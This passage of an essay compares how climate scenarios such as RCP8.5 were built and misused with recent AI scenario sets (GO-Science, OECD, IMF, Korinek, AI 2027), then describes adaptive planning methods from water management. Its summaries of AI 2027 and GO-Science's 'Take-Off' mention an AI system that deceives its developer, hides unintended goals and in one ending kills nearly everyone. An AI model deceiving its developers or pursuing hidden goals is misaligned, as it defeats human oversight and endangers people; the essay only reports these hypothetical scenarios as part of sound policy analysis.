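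In 2001 the IPCC used the SRES scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, but it attached no probabilities to the scenarios. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers cannot judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its likelihood. He argued that if the experts refused to estimate it, users who knew less about the subject would make their own guesses.

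Some users did that. In *Science* the same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all the SRES scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C. With equal weights, the result depends on which scenarios people happened to write. In the table above, two of the five best estimates exceed 3°C, so a reader might infer a 40 per cent chance of passing that level. If the IPCC had left out SSP1-1.9, the same reasoning would give 50 per cent. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) makes the related point that the usual measure of scenario uncertainty would probably shrink if researchers ran more scenarios from the middle of the range.

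Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, and nobody can observe the 21st century repeatedly. Emissions depend on social choices that people have yet to make. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that if experts gave probabilities anyway, policymakers would mistake opinions for measurements and overlook how uncertain the future was. People also react to projections, so a forecast of severe warming could prove wrong because it persuaded governments to cut emissions.

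Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the odds could not be calculated from records of past centuries, but people can still estimate them, as they do for elections, which also happen only once and depend on human choices. Knight's point about single decisions also supports Schneider, since a city that builds a sea wall for 3°C of warming has in effect judged 5°C too unlikely to justify paying for more protection. But the many users of a shared set of scenarios would still have to agree on whose odds to adopt.

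*Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) used a simple model of population, economic growth and energy technology to simulate many possible futures. Emissions exceeded those of SSP5-8.5 in only a small fraction of them, and the paper recommended SSP3-7.0 and SSP4-6.0 as better baselines. This was a useful warning about the highest scenario, but the probabilities were conditional on climate policy not changing. SSP3-7.0, one of the recommended baselines, now has a higher temperature in 2100 than any scenario in CMIP's new set.

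Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities because they say the necessary judgements are not widely shared. But they require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. They also expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, since they designed both to be at the edge of plausibility. In a partial concession to Schneider, the designers now make a rough judgement about likelihood and leave finer estimates to other researchers.

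### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 shows what can happen when users assign a likelihood to a scenario whose designers gave it none. It was reasonable when it appeared in 2011. Global CO₂ emissions had grown by 30 per cent over the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50 per cent (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*), and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. Its designers meant it to sit at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. They stated that "no likelihood or preference" was attached to any of the pathways (Carbon Brief, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*).

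Many researchers nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". It was the only one of the four RCPs that described a world without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for showing what such policy could prevent. But emissions without climate policy could follow many paths, and RCP8.5 was near the top of the range. Researchers also had a practical reason to use it. When they run one climate model many times to separate the effect of emissions from natural variability, they often run only the highest scenario, because the changes are usually larger there, particularly in temperature extremes.

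In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. The evidence against doing so was already strong. A 2017 paper had calculated that RCP8.5 would require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and described this as "exceptionally unlikely". Emissions were also no longer growing fast enough to match the scenario. One of Hausfather and Peters's concerns, Scientific American reported, was that presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome could make the Paris Agreement's goals seem less achievable than they are.

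The climatologist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). He pointed out that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. His worry about how people would use the argument was fair, but it had no bearing on how much coal the world was likely to burn.

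Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy made a stronger defence of RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later in 2020. They found that total CO₂ emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5. Totals matter because warming depends mainly on how much CO₂ has accumulated. They also projected emissions to 2050 under existing and announced policies, and RCP8.5 was again the closest match. They argued that it was still the most useful of the four pathways for planning only as far as mid-century.

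However, a close match by 2020 is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had barely diverged by 2020. Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that the match also depended on estimates of emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, which are much less certain than estimates for fossil fuels. For fossil fuels alone, projected emissions were well below RCP8.5 by 2050. Schwalm and colleagues had a case for using the scenario in some near-term studies, but did not show that it described where the world was heading for the rest of the century.

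Expert opinion has since moved gradually towards Hausfather and Peters. In 2021, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report rated the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios as low, in a brief passage (quoted in *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century*, 2024). But that same year, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences and a former IPCC co-chair wrote that it was still "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway (quoted in Pielke, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, 2026). In 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues called emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible.

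They attribute the change to cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Pielke disagrees that policy or cheap renewables made the difference. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path implied by current policies, and that the rest comes from a baseline that was never very likely. If he is right, governments that measure their success against RCP8.5 are taking credit for avoiding a future that probably would not have happened anyway.

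Pielke also says that tens of thousands of papers using these scenarios rest on "a foundation of sand". This is too sweeping, because a study of what 4°C of warming would do to wheat harvests can still be correct if the world warms by less, and its findings may still be needed. Hausfather calculates that under the Medium scenario, warming has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a 25 per cent chance by 2150. Pielke's criticism does apply to studies that presented those harvests as the expected future, and to any regulation that relied on them.

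The label also caused political problems. In May 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC had made no such admission, did not own the scenario, and had never presented it as a prediction. But scientists had called it "business as usual" for years, so many people could easily believe it was a prediction.

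### What made the shared sets work

Despite this misuse, CMIP's scenarios let thousands of researchers build on one another's results for decades, partly because the different disciplines shared a physical quantity. An economist can estimate the emissions that lead to 4.5 W/m² without knowing how clouds form, and a physicist can simulate the resulting climate without an opinion on trade policy. The scenarios in the new set are named after emissions, which are also measurable, in tonnes. An equivalent set for AI would need a quantity that people with very different expectations could all accept.

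The sets also stayed useful because emissions and the climate both change slowly. In the previous round of CMIP, about five years passed between the first economic modelling and the last climate runs, by which time 2015 to 2020 had already passed. Most of the results were still usable, because global emissions rarely change by more than a few per cent a year and CO₂ builds up over decades. Engineers who plan flood defences, such as those on the Thames and in the Netherlands, can therefore work with one set for years. The scenarios with the fastest changes went out of date first. SSP1-1.9, for example, assumed steep cuts from 2020 and within a few years no longer matched actual emissions.

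A lasting institution, CMIP, maintains the scenarios. It starts a new round every six or seven years, and a group within it, ScenarioMIP, revises them. For the latest round, ScenarioMIP adjusted the scenarios to match measured emissions up to 2023, consulted an advisory group of about 80 people and held public reviews. It also chose one official version of each scenario, so that every laboratory uses the same emissions for "Medium".

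This arrangement gives a few people a lot of influence. Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, counts 29 creators of the new dataset, 16 of them affiliated with either IIASA in Austria or PIK in Germany. Some concentration is expected, because expertise in this kind of modelling is rare. But Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement, and a small group makes that judgement for everyone who uses the dataset. Correction is also slow. Nine years passed between the 2017 paper on coal and the publication of a dataset without a scenario like RCP8.5, although researchers could have stopped calling it "business as usual" at any time.

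## Scenarios of AI development

No organisation coordinates AI scenarios the way CMIP coordinates climate scenarios. Since 2023, governments, international bodies and small research groups have written their own, with different end dates and different views of what drives events. Most official sets describe several futures without indicating which is most likely. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), instead follows a single path almost month by month to late 2027 and then offers two endings.

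### Scenarios written for governments

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios quickly in 2023 for an international AI safety summit that November. According to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (GO-Science, 2025), they combine five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. The team set two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations, and discarded those that made no sense. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they found most varied and informative. This method covered more uncertainties than the port authority's two axes, but it relied on a vote to decide which futures to drop.

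The five scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, so the set is more pessimistic than a fair sample of what might happen.

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, presents three scenarios based on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks human brains can do. In the "business as usual" scenario there is no limit, and workers whose jobs AI takes over can move to harder ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If there is a limit, AI may eventually reach it and become artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to perform any intellectual task a human can. The other two scenarios assume that this takes 20 years and five years. Korinek ran all three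 through an economic model. Wages rise at first in every scenario, but in the two AGI scenarios they collapse as AGI approaches, while output grows much faster.

Korinek also gave very rough probabilities, putting each scenario above 10 per cent. Since only one of the three can happen, none can be above 80 per cent. Officials who accept these bounds can still disagree widely about the odds, but a finance ministry that accepts them has a reason to prepare for all three scenarios. By October 2024, in the Joint Vienna Institute slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek had shortened the fast scenario to between three and five years and still put each of the three above 10 per cent.

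In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Its four scenarios differ only in what AI can do. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours, but it needs detailed instructions and somebody to check its work. If progress slows, it handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, it completes many professional tasks that take a month. If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at mental work and pursues broad goals that it can revise as circumstances change.

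These paths differ because several technical questions are unresolved. More computing power and data have made models predictably better so far, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. Developers have also improved models by rewarding correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them, but nobody knows how far the gains will carry over to work without clear answers. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four paths, and did not assign probabilities to them.

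The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which replaced the first British set of scenarios in June 2026, contain very similar scenarios in which AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. In GO-Science's "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, though AI still writes nearly all software. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029, and the leading system hides goals that its developers never intended. GO-Science also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which AI can do most remote work but people stay involved and many new jobs appear.

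The agreement between the three documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were not written independently. Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input, and GO-Science lists Hobbs among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on its new set of scenarios.

| Scenario set | Intended users | Horizon | What varies | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | UK policymakers | 2030 | Capability, access, safety, use, cooperation | None |
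| Korinek | Economic policymakers | 5 to 20 years | Whether and when AGI arrives | Each above 10% |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | General readers and policymakers | 2027, with endings into the 2030s | One path, then a choice to race or slow down | Only in separate forecasts |
| Hobbs and colleagues | OECD governments | 2030 | Pace of progress | None |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Governments | 2030 | Pace of progress | None |
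| GO-Science, second set | All UK departments | 2030 | The first five, with job losses as a sixth | None |

### What officials do with them

In December 2025 the IMF tested two scenarios with about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho et al., 2026) reports that both scenarios assumed AI would match human experts within five years. The heads of leading AI companies gave this timeline, which is much faster than most economic forecasts. Because both scenarios made the same assumption about AI's capabilities, the participants could concentrate on how fast the economy would adopt it. In one scenario, regulation, public resistance and a lack of infrastructure slow adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt the companies' promises. In the other, adoption is so fast that some firms operate with few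 employees or none.

Six groups worked out what would happen if policies stayed the same, and then how governments would probably respond. They expected wage tax revenue to shrink just as more people needed support, and benefits tied to employment to work less well. These pressures were stronger with fast adoption but appeared in both scenarios, so a benefit system that depends less on having had a job looks like a robust choice, but only if AI becomes very capable. The exercise could not show what a country would lose by rebuilding its benefit system if AI did not become that capable.

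Barhoumi and colleagues write that there is no single "baseline" AI future, yet they name the slower of their two scenarios "baseline diffusion". Korinek likewise calls AGI in 20 years his "baseline". Climate researchers' experience with "business as usual" is a good reason to avoid such labels.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the second GO-Science set, keeping the three scenarios with advanced AI and dropping the two slower ones. It reasoned that the question for health policy was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. The department made this judgement about likelihood because the scenarios' designers had declined to. Schneider had warned that users of climate scenarios would likewise make their own judgements if the designers offered none. Dropping the slower scenarios could leave hospitals short of staff. If they train fewer radiologists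 because they expect AI to read scans, they will regret it most in a future like Slow Burn, which the department did not examine.

GO-Science reports that departments have used its first set of scenarios widely and that it is in regular demand. This is encouraging evidence of interest, but it would be more useful to know which policies the departments changed as a result.

### How *AI 2027* turns an assumption into dates

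AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI models to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better algorithms, meaning better methods of training and running models. AI 2027 estimates how much AI speeds up work on algorithms at each stage. In the scenario, each new model makes the research faster, so the next model arrives sooner.

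| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of progress on algorithms | Time needed for a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help human programmers | 1.5 times normal | 8 months |
| January 2027 | Nearly match top experts at research engineering | 3 times | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Write code better than the best human | 4 times | 3 months |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 times | About a week |

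The figure for March 2027 may seem low, given that OpenBrain is by then running 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder. AI 2027 explains that writing code is only part of research, and that researchers must still wait for experiments that take a lot of computing power. Research speeds up so much by September because the AI can then also choose which experiments are worth running.

Meanwhile, China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be deceiving the company, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee continues at full speed to stay ahead of China, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and build a system they can trust, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

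The scenario depends on AI coding tools making research much faster, but early trials gave conflicting results on whether they speed up even ordinary programming. Hobbs and colleagues cite one set of trials at large companies in which programmers completed tasks 26 per cent faster with AI. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20 per cent slower with it, although they believed it had made them faster. Both results predate the 2026 models, so they cannot settle the question.

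The dates come partly from a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which doubles at fairly regular intervals. The authors gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, the total time for any number of doublings is never more than

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / 0.1 = 60 months

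After five years, then, the AI could complete a task of any length, even if it could manage only very short ones at the start. A critic who writes as titotal objected in 2025 that the forecast relied heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, with little evidence for it. The reasoning was that long tasks have a lot in common, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. That is plausible, but the date depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time than the last, the AI reaches that point after ten years instead of five.

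### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* gives dates and figures, so people can check its predictions. A self-assessment of the predictions for 2025 produced an estimate, later revised, that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder, due 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a result that showed their forecast had been too fast. But a fairly good score for 2025 is little evidence about the most disputed part of the scenario, because AI had hardly begun to accelerate research that year. The four climate pathways also looked much alike in their first years.

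Kokotajlo and colleagues report that a scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. They admit that it got many other things wrong. This record is better evidence than most forecasters can offer, but Kokotajlo and colleagues chose which successes to list, and the list does not show how many predictions failed.

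Critics object that readers mistake a story as vivid as *AI 2027* for a forecast. The headline of The Star's newspaper column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) is some evidence of this, although the column's text calls *AI 2027* "a detailed fictional scenario". *AI 2027* makes the mistake easy by opening with "We predict" and claiming that superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. Its detail also invites the conjunction fallacy. Having two endings only partly remedies this, because both share the same story up to October 2027.

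Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledged in an interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. He also said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He and his co-authors later added a note to their website explaining that, at publication, 2027 was the single year they considered most likely for AGI, but their medians were later.

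A forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year for AGI and still think it will probably arrive later. Suppose they give it a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spread the other 55 per cent thinly over later years. AGI is then more likely to arrive after 2029 than by the end of it, which few readers would guess from the title *AI 2027*. The report's defence of detail is convincing, because a planner can find more gaps in a specific story than in a vague one. It would be stronger if the report had included a second, equally detailed story in which research did not accelerate. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* does something like this, with several scenarios that each have two endings. In one of them, "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits and ends up doing useful but narrow jobs.

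### A rival picture

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which also appeared in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will have to reorganise for AI too, and will do so most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Much human work would then consist of directing and checking AI.

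The evidence on adoption is mixed. GO-Science reports that only about a quarter of British firms use AI, and that less than a third of employees in those firms use it. But the number of weekly ChatGPT users rose from 100 million to 800 million in about two years, over four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions grew at the same stage. Individuals have adopted AI quickly, while organisations have adopted it more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

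Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent the events in *AI 2027*, however, because only one company has to adopt AI for research to accelerate. Narayanan and Kapoor can rule out that scenario only if research also faces limits that more AI labour cannot remove, such as the time experiments take. In a joint article later in 2025, authors from both sides agreed that AI had so far behaved like a normal technology, but that AI able to do everything people can do would not behave like one.

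Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published two months later, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is much more demanding, as it requires AI to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

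The two dates are compatible if AI takes 22 years to get from software to every other kind of office work. In *AI 2027*, however, less than a year passes between a superhuman coder and AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly the second milestone follows the first. A useful set of scenarios should include both a short gap and a long one, even for people who agree on when the coder will arrive.

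### Whether AI could have reference scenarios

Shared scenarios would let economists compare unemployment projections, as climate laboratories compare warming projections. GO-Science wants its second set of scenarios to be a common starting point for all British government departments, so that the health and defence ministries do not plan for incompatible futures. An international equivalent would need a common variable, like radiative forcing in climate research.

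Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest candidate to measure. It has more than quadrupled each year for frontier models since 2010, according to Hobbs and colleagues, and by 2030 developers could plausibly use 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. But algorithms also improve, and the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continues for five years, a training run will achieve what would have taken about 180 times as much compute at the start. If each halving takes 16 months instead, the factor is only about 13. Two researchers could therefore use the same compute scenario and still imagine models with very different capabilities. Climate researchers face similar uncertainty about how much warming a given amount of CO₂ causes, but they can narrow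 it with physics.

The length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, shows more about its abilities than a number of calculations does, and is more useful to economists. The official scenario sets already use this measure informally. Hobbs and colleagues plot their four scenarios by the length of software task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, and GO-Science's middle trajectory has AI completing tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. But most of the data come from software, and GO-Science warns that they do not measure messier work or show how widely people will adopt AI. Task length also can't distinguish the AI in Take-Off, which can pursue goals over any length of time, from a still more capable system.

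A capability index would combine many abilities into one score. The OECD has nine indicators, from language to physical manipulation, each with five levels, the highest equivalent to human performance. If one AI system scored 4 on all nine, and another scored 5 on the six that concern language, social skills and thought but only 2 on vision, manipulation and robotics, both would average 4. Yet the second could replace many office workers and almost no builders. The effects of different greenhouse gases can be added together because they are all measured as radiative forcing, but there is no common unit for abilities as different as conversation and dexterity.

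The meaning of a scenario's score can also change over time. GO-Science scores AI capability from 1 to 5, relative to what experts think plausible at the time. Its 2023 scenario of moderately capable, widely available AI scored 3. The successor to that scenario scores 1, even though it includes AI that beats experts at software engineering. Anyone comparing studies that used the two sets of scenarios would have to check what each score meant.

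Task length is the best of the three for now, if each scenario also states what AI can do outside software. Researchers could combine a few such trajectories with different rates of adoption, much as climate researchers combine forcing levels with scenarios of how society develops. The IMF exercise already combined one trajectory with two rates of adoption. Capability and adoption would be harder to separate than the two parts of a climate scenario, because adoption affects capability. Sales pay for computing power, and AI that developers use in their own research may improve the next model, a feedback that drives the rest of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

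The set of scenarios would also go out of date quickly. The first GO-Science scenarios, written in 2023, were not published until April 2025, and GO-Science replaced them 14 months later. Scenarios can be revised continuously. Germany's appliedAI Institute, which published *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), keeps a 36-month outlook online and uses AI to find relevant news for its experts to review. But if the scenarios change every month, a study from March is no longer comparable with one from August. Publishing a numbered edition once a year and keeping old editions available would be a reasonable compromise.

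A harder problem is that AI scenarios can affect the outcomes they describe, because the companies involved will read them. Only a few companies build frontier models, so their decisions could make a scenario come true or prevent it. Readers of climate scenarios have less influence, since billions of people produce emissions and no single reader can change the total much. If a widely used AI scenario shows one company gaining an unbeatable lead in 2029, its rivals may spend more to keep up. If another describes the theft of a model, developers may improve their security and prevent the theft, which would make the scenario look wrong even though it was useful. Politicians read these scenarios too. US Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

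Companies would also have reasons to influence an official set of scenarios. A developer raising money benefits if governments plan for rapid progress, while one that wants to avoid regulation benefits if they plan for slow progress. Excluding developers would make the scenarios worse, because they know things that outsiders don't. A co-founder of Google DeepMind is among the experts GO-Science thanks, and the company took part in the IMF exercise. The organisation in charge could use developers' evidence without letting them decide which scenarios to include, and could publish the changes each company requested. It could also state every assumption about companies' behaviour in the scenario as a condition, such as "no developer delays a release for safety reasons before 2030". If a developer reads the scenario and then does delay a release, researchers will know that the condition failed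 and can move to a scenario in which companies slow down.

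## Plans with signposts, triggers and lead times

Scenarios can show planners where a policy might fail, but planners still have to decide what to do first and when to change course. Several methods tie these decisions to observations. Planners monitor signposts, such as the port authority's container traffic, and give each one a trigger, the value at which a planned action starts. They also have to allow for lead time, the time between deciding to act and the action protecting anyone. Many of the worked examples come from water management, where planners use climate scenarios and large works take decades to build.

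### Finding what a plan takes for granted

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Military planners had usually extended current trends into a single most likely future, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, no single future seemed very likely. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start instead from an existing plan and ask what has to stay true for it to work.

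Planners first list the organisation's important assumptions, meaning those that would force it to change its plans significantly if they proved false. They pick out the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period and choose signposts that would show this happening. They then look for two kinds of action to take now. A shaping action makes the assumption more or less likely to fail, as when an army pays for research to protect its lead in long-range weapons. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the failure, as when picnic hosts, who can't stop the rain, put the barbecue under the eaves beforehand.

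Dewar and colleagues wanted experts to say which changes would matter without having to predict them. They asked 16 people to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess what the Army now did. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. One question was whether the United Nations had enough military strength to enforce sanctions. If so, the Army could no longer assume it would play a primary role in keeping the world stable.

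Planners who consider only the most likely ways an assumption could fail can miss the one that happens. The Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways that could have changed, and the one that happened, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, would not have seemed the most plausible.

Good signposts are hard to find. The United Nations could settle one conflict without having become the world's police force, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even settling seven in a row would not prove that it had. Technology is easier to monitor because armies know roughly how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a working weapon. An opponent may also fake a signal, so planners should prefer signposts that are hard to manipulate.

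Planners can't take every precaution at once, so they have to decide which ones can wait. Dewar and colleagues first ask whether there will be any warning that an assumption behind the plan is failing. If there will, an action can wait only if the warning would come early enough for the action to take effect. If there won't, the action can wait only if it could be completed quickly after the assumption fails. All other actions are candidates for taking now.

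Dewar and colleagues admit that following one plan over time can't prove that the method behind it works, because nobody knows how a different plan would have done. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful. This is a weak test, because planners may like methods that don't help them.

### Testing a plan in hundreds of futures

Computer simulation partly gets around this problem, because analysts can run two plans through the same futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's version, called robust decision making, as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast and simulate how it performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then use statistics to find the conditions that separate the failures from the successes, revise the plan to deal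 with those conditions, and run it again.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, tried this with its 2005 plan. The agency intended to use 75 per cent more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water by 2025, but it had not considered climate change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how analysts tested the plan against 200 futures, all with declining rainfall. They varied how much water reached the aquifers, how quickly the agency built its projects and how much imported water cost, among other things. They counted the plan as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20 per cent above the expected cost. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

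Most of these failures had three causes in common: precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change cut imported supplies by more than the agency expected. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan should do reasonably well unless all three happen together. The agency's managers could therefore concentrate on that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

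The analysts then made the plan adaptive. The signpost was the agency's supply reserve, the difference between the water it could obtain and the water its customers needed. If the five-year average reserve fell below a set level, the simulated agency captured more storm water and helped customers save water. This change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30, a reduction that Robert Lempert and David Groves put at 72 per cent in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010). The agency also chose to expand its recycling and groundwater storage early, which left 25 failures.

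As with the climate scenarios, the share of futures in which the plan failed depends on which futures the analysts chose, so it is not a probability. The analysts left out every wet future. The simulated managers always acted when the reserve fell below the trigger, but real managers may not.

The study is also weaker evidence for waiting than it first appears. In the model, almost all the failures disappeared if the agency took every measure immediately. Early action would also save money, since the agency expected local water to cost less than imports. RAND explains that managers might still hold back because moving so fast would use too much staff time and community goodwill. The model did not include either factor, so the case for waiting depends on the managers' judgement of them.

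The method can also show which assumption a political dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the cost to taxpayers depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and on how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, the guarantee saved money. Congress renewed it, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate, though this is RAND's judgment of its own work.

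### Drawing a map of later choices

A water agency can start a conservation programme fairly quickly. Larger construction projects take much longer, and building one may rule out another, so planners also have to think about the order in which they act. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a method for this and illustrates it with the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods.

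An adaptation tipping point is the set of conditions under which a measure no longer meets its objective. The date when this happens is the measure's "sell-by date". A dike built for 50 cm of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at 50 cm in every scenario, but the date might be 2070 in one and 2120 in another. Planners can therefore agree on the tipping point without agreeing on the date.

Haasnoot and colleagues divide the method into ten steps, which come down to the following.

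1. Planners define success in terms they can measure. For the lake, it meant no floods for a century, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature.
2. They run the current policy through several scenarios to see when it falls short. The Dutch scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 cm by 2100 and the population, then 16 million, reaching anything from 12 to 24 million.
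3. They list possible measures and estimate a sell-by date for each.
4. They draw the possible sequences as a map that looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line, its tipping point is the terminus, and the stations show where planners can change to another measure.
5. People with different priorities choose the routes they prefer, and the planners look for first steps that the routes share.
6. The planners decide what to do now to keep later routes open, and choose signposts and triggers for changing lines.
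7. They carry out the first measures and monitor the signposts.

The table shows some of the estimates for the lake, based on expert judgement and earlier modelling.

| Measure | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | Minor |
| Raise the lake by 10 cm in spring | 2050–2060 | Minor |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding region | 2050–2070 | Low |
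| Raise the lake by 60 cm in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 metres in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |

Haasnoot and colleagues point out that starting with the largest measure would be illogical, because it may never be necessary and remains available later. Using water more efficiently costs less and gives planners decades to learn more. People who wanted strong government control, environmental protection or free markets could all accept it as a first step, although they disagreed about what should come next.

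Some measures rule out others. As the sea rises, the Dutch must either raise the lake so that excess water still drains into the sea by gravity, or build large pumps and keep the lake at its present level. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water. New buildings on the shore could also make a higher lake impractical, so Haasnoot and colleagues suggest planning rules to keep the option open. Landowners may then have to accept restrictions even if the lake is never raised.

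The dates also depend on how planners define success. Haasnoot and colleagues first expected the current policy to last about 30 years, but newer model results suggested about 50 years if the country really accepted a shortage once in ten years. Policymakers sometimes keep such targets vague, so nobody can say when a measure has reached its tipping point.

The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply, included the lake study in its guide to adaptive planning. Flood defences can have long lead times. According to ClimateChangePost, those the Dutch began after the disastrous North Sea flood of 1953 took about half a century to complete.

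### The Thames Estuary

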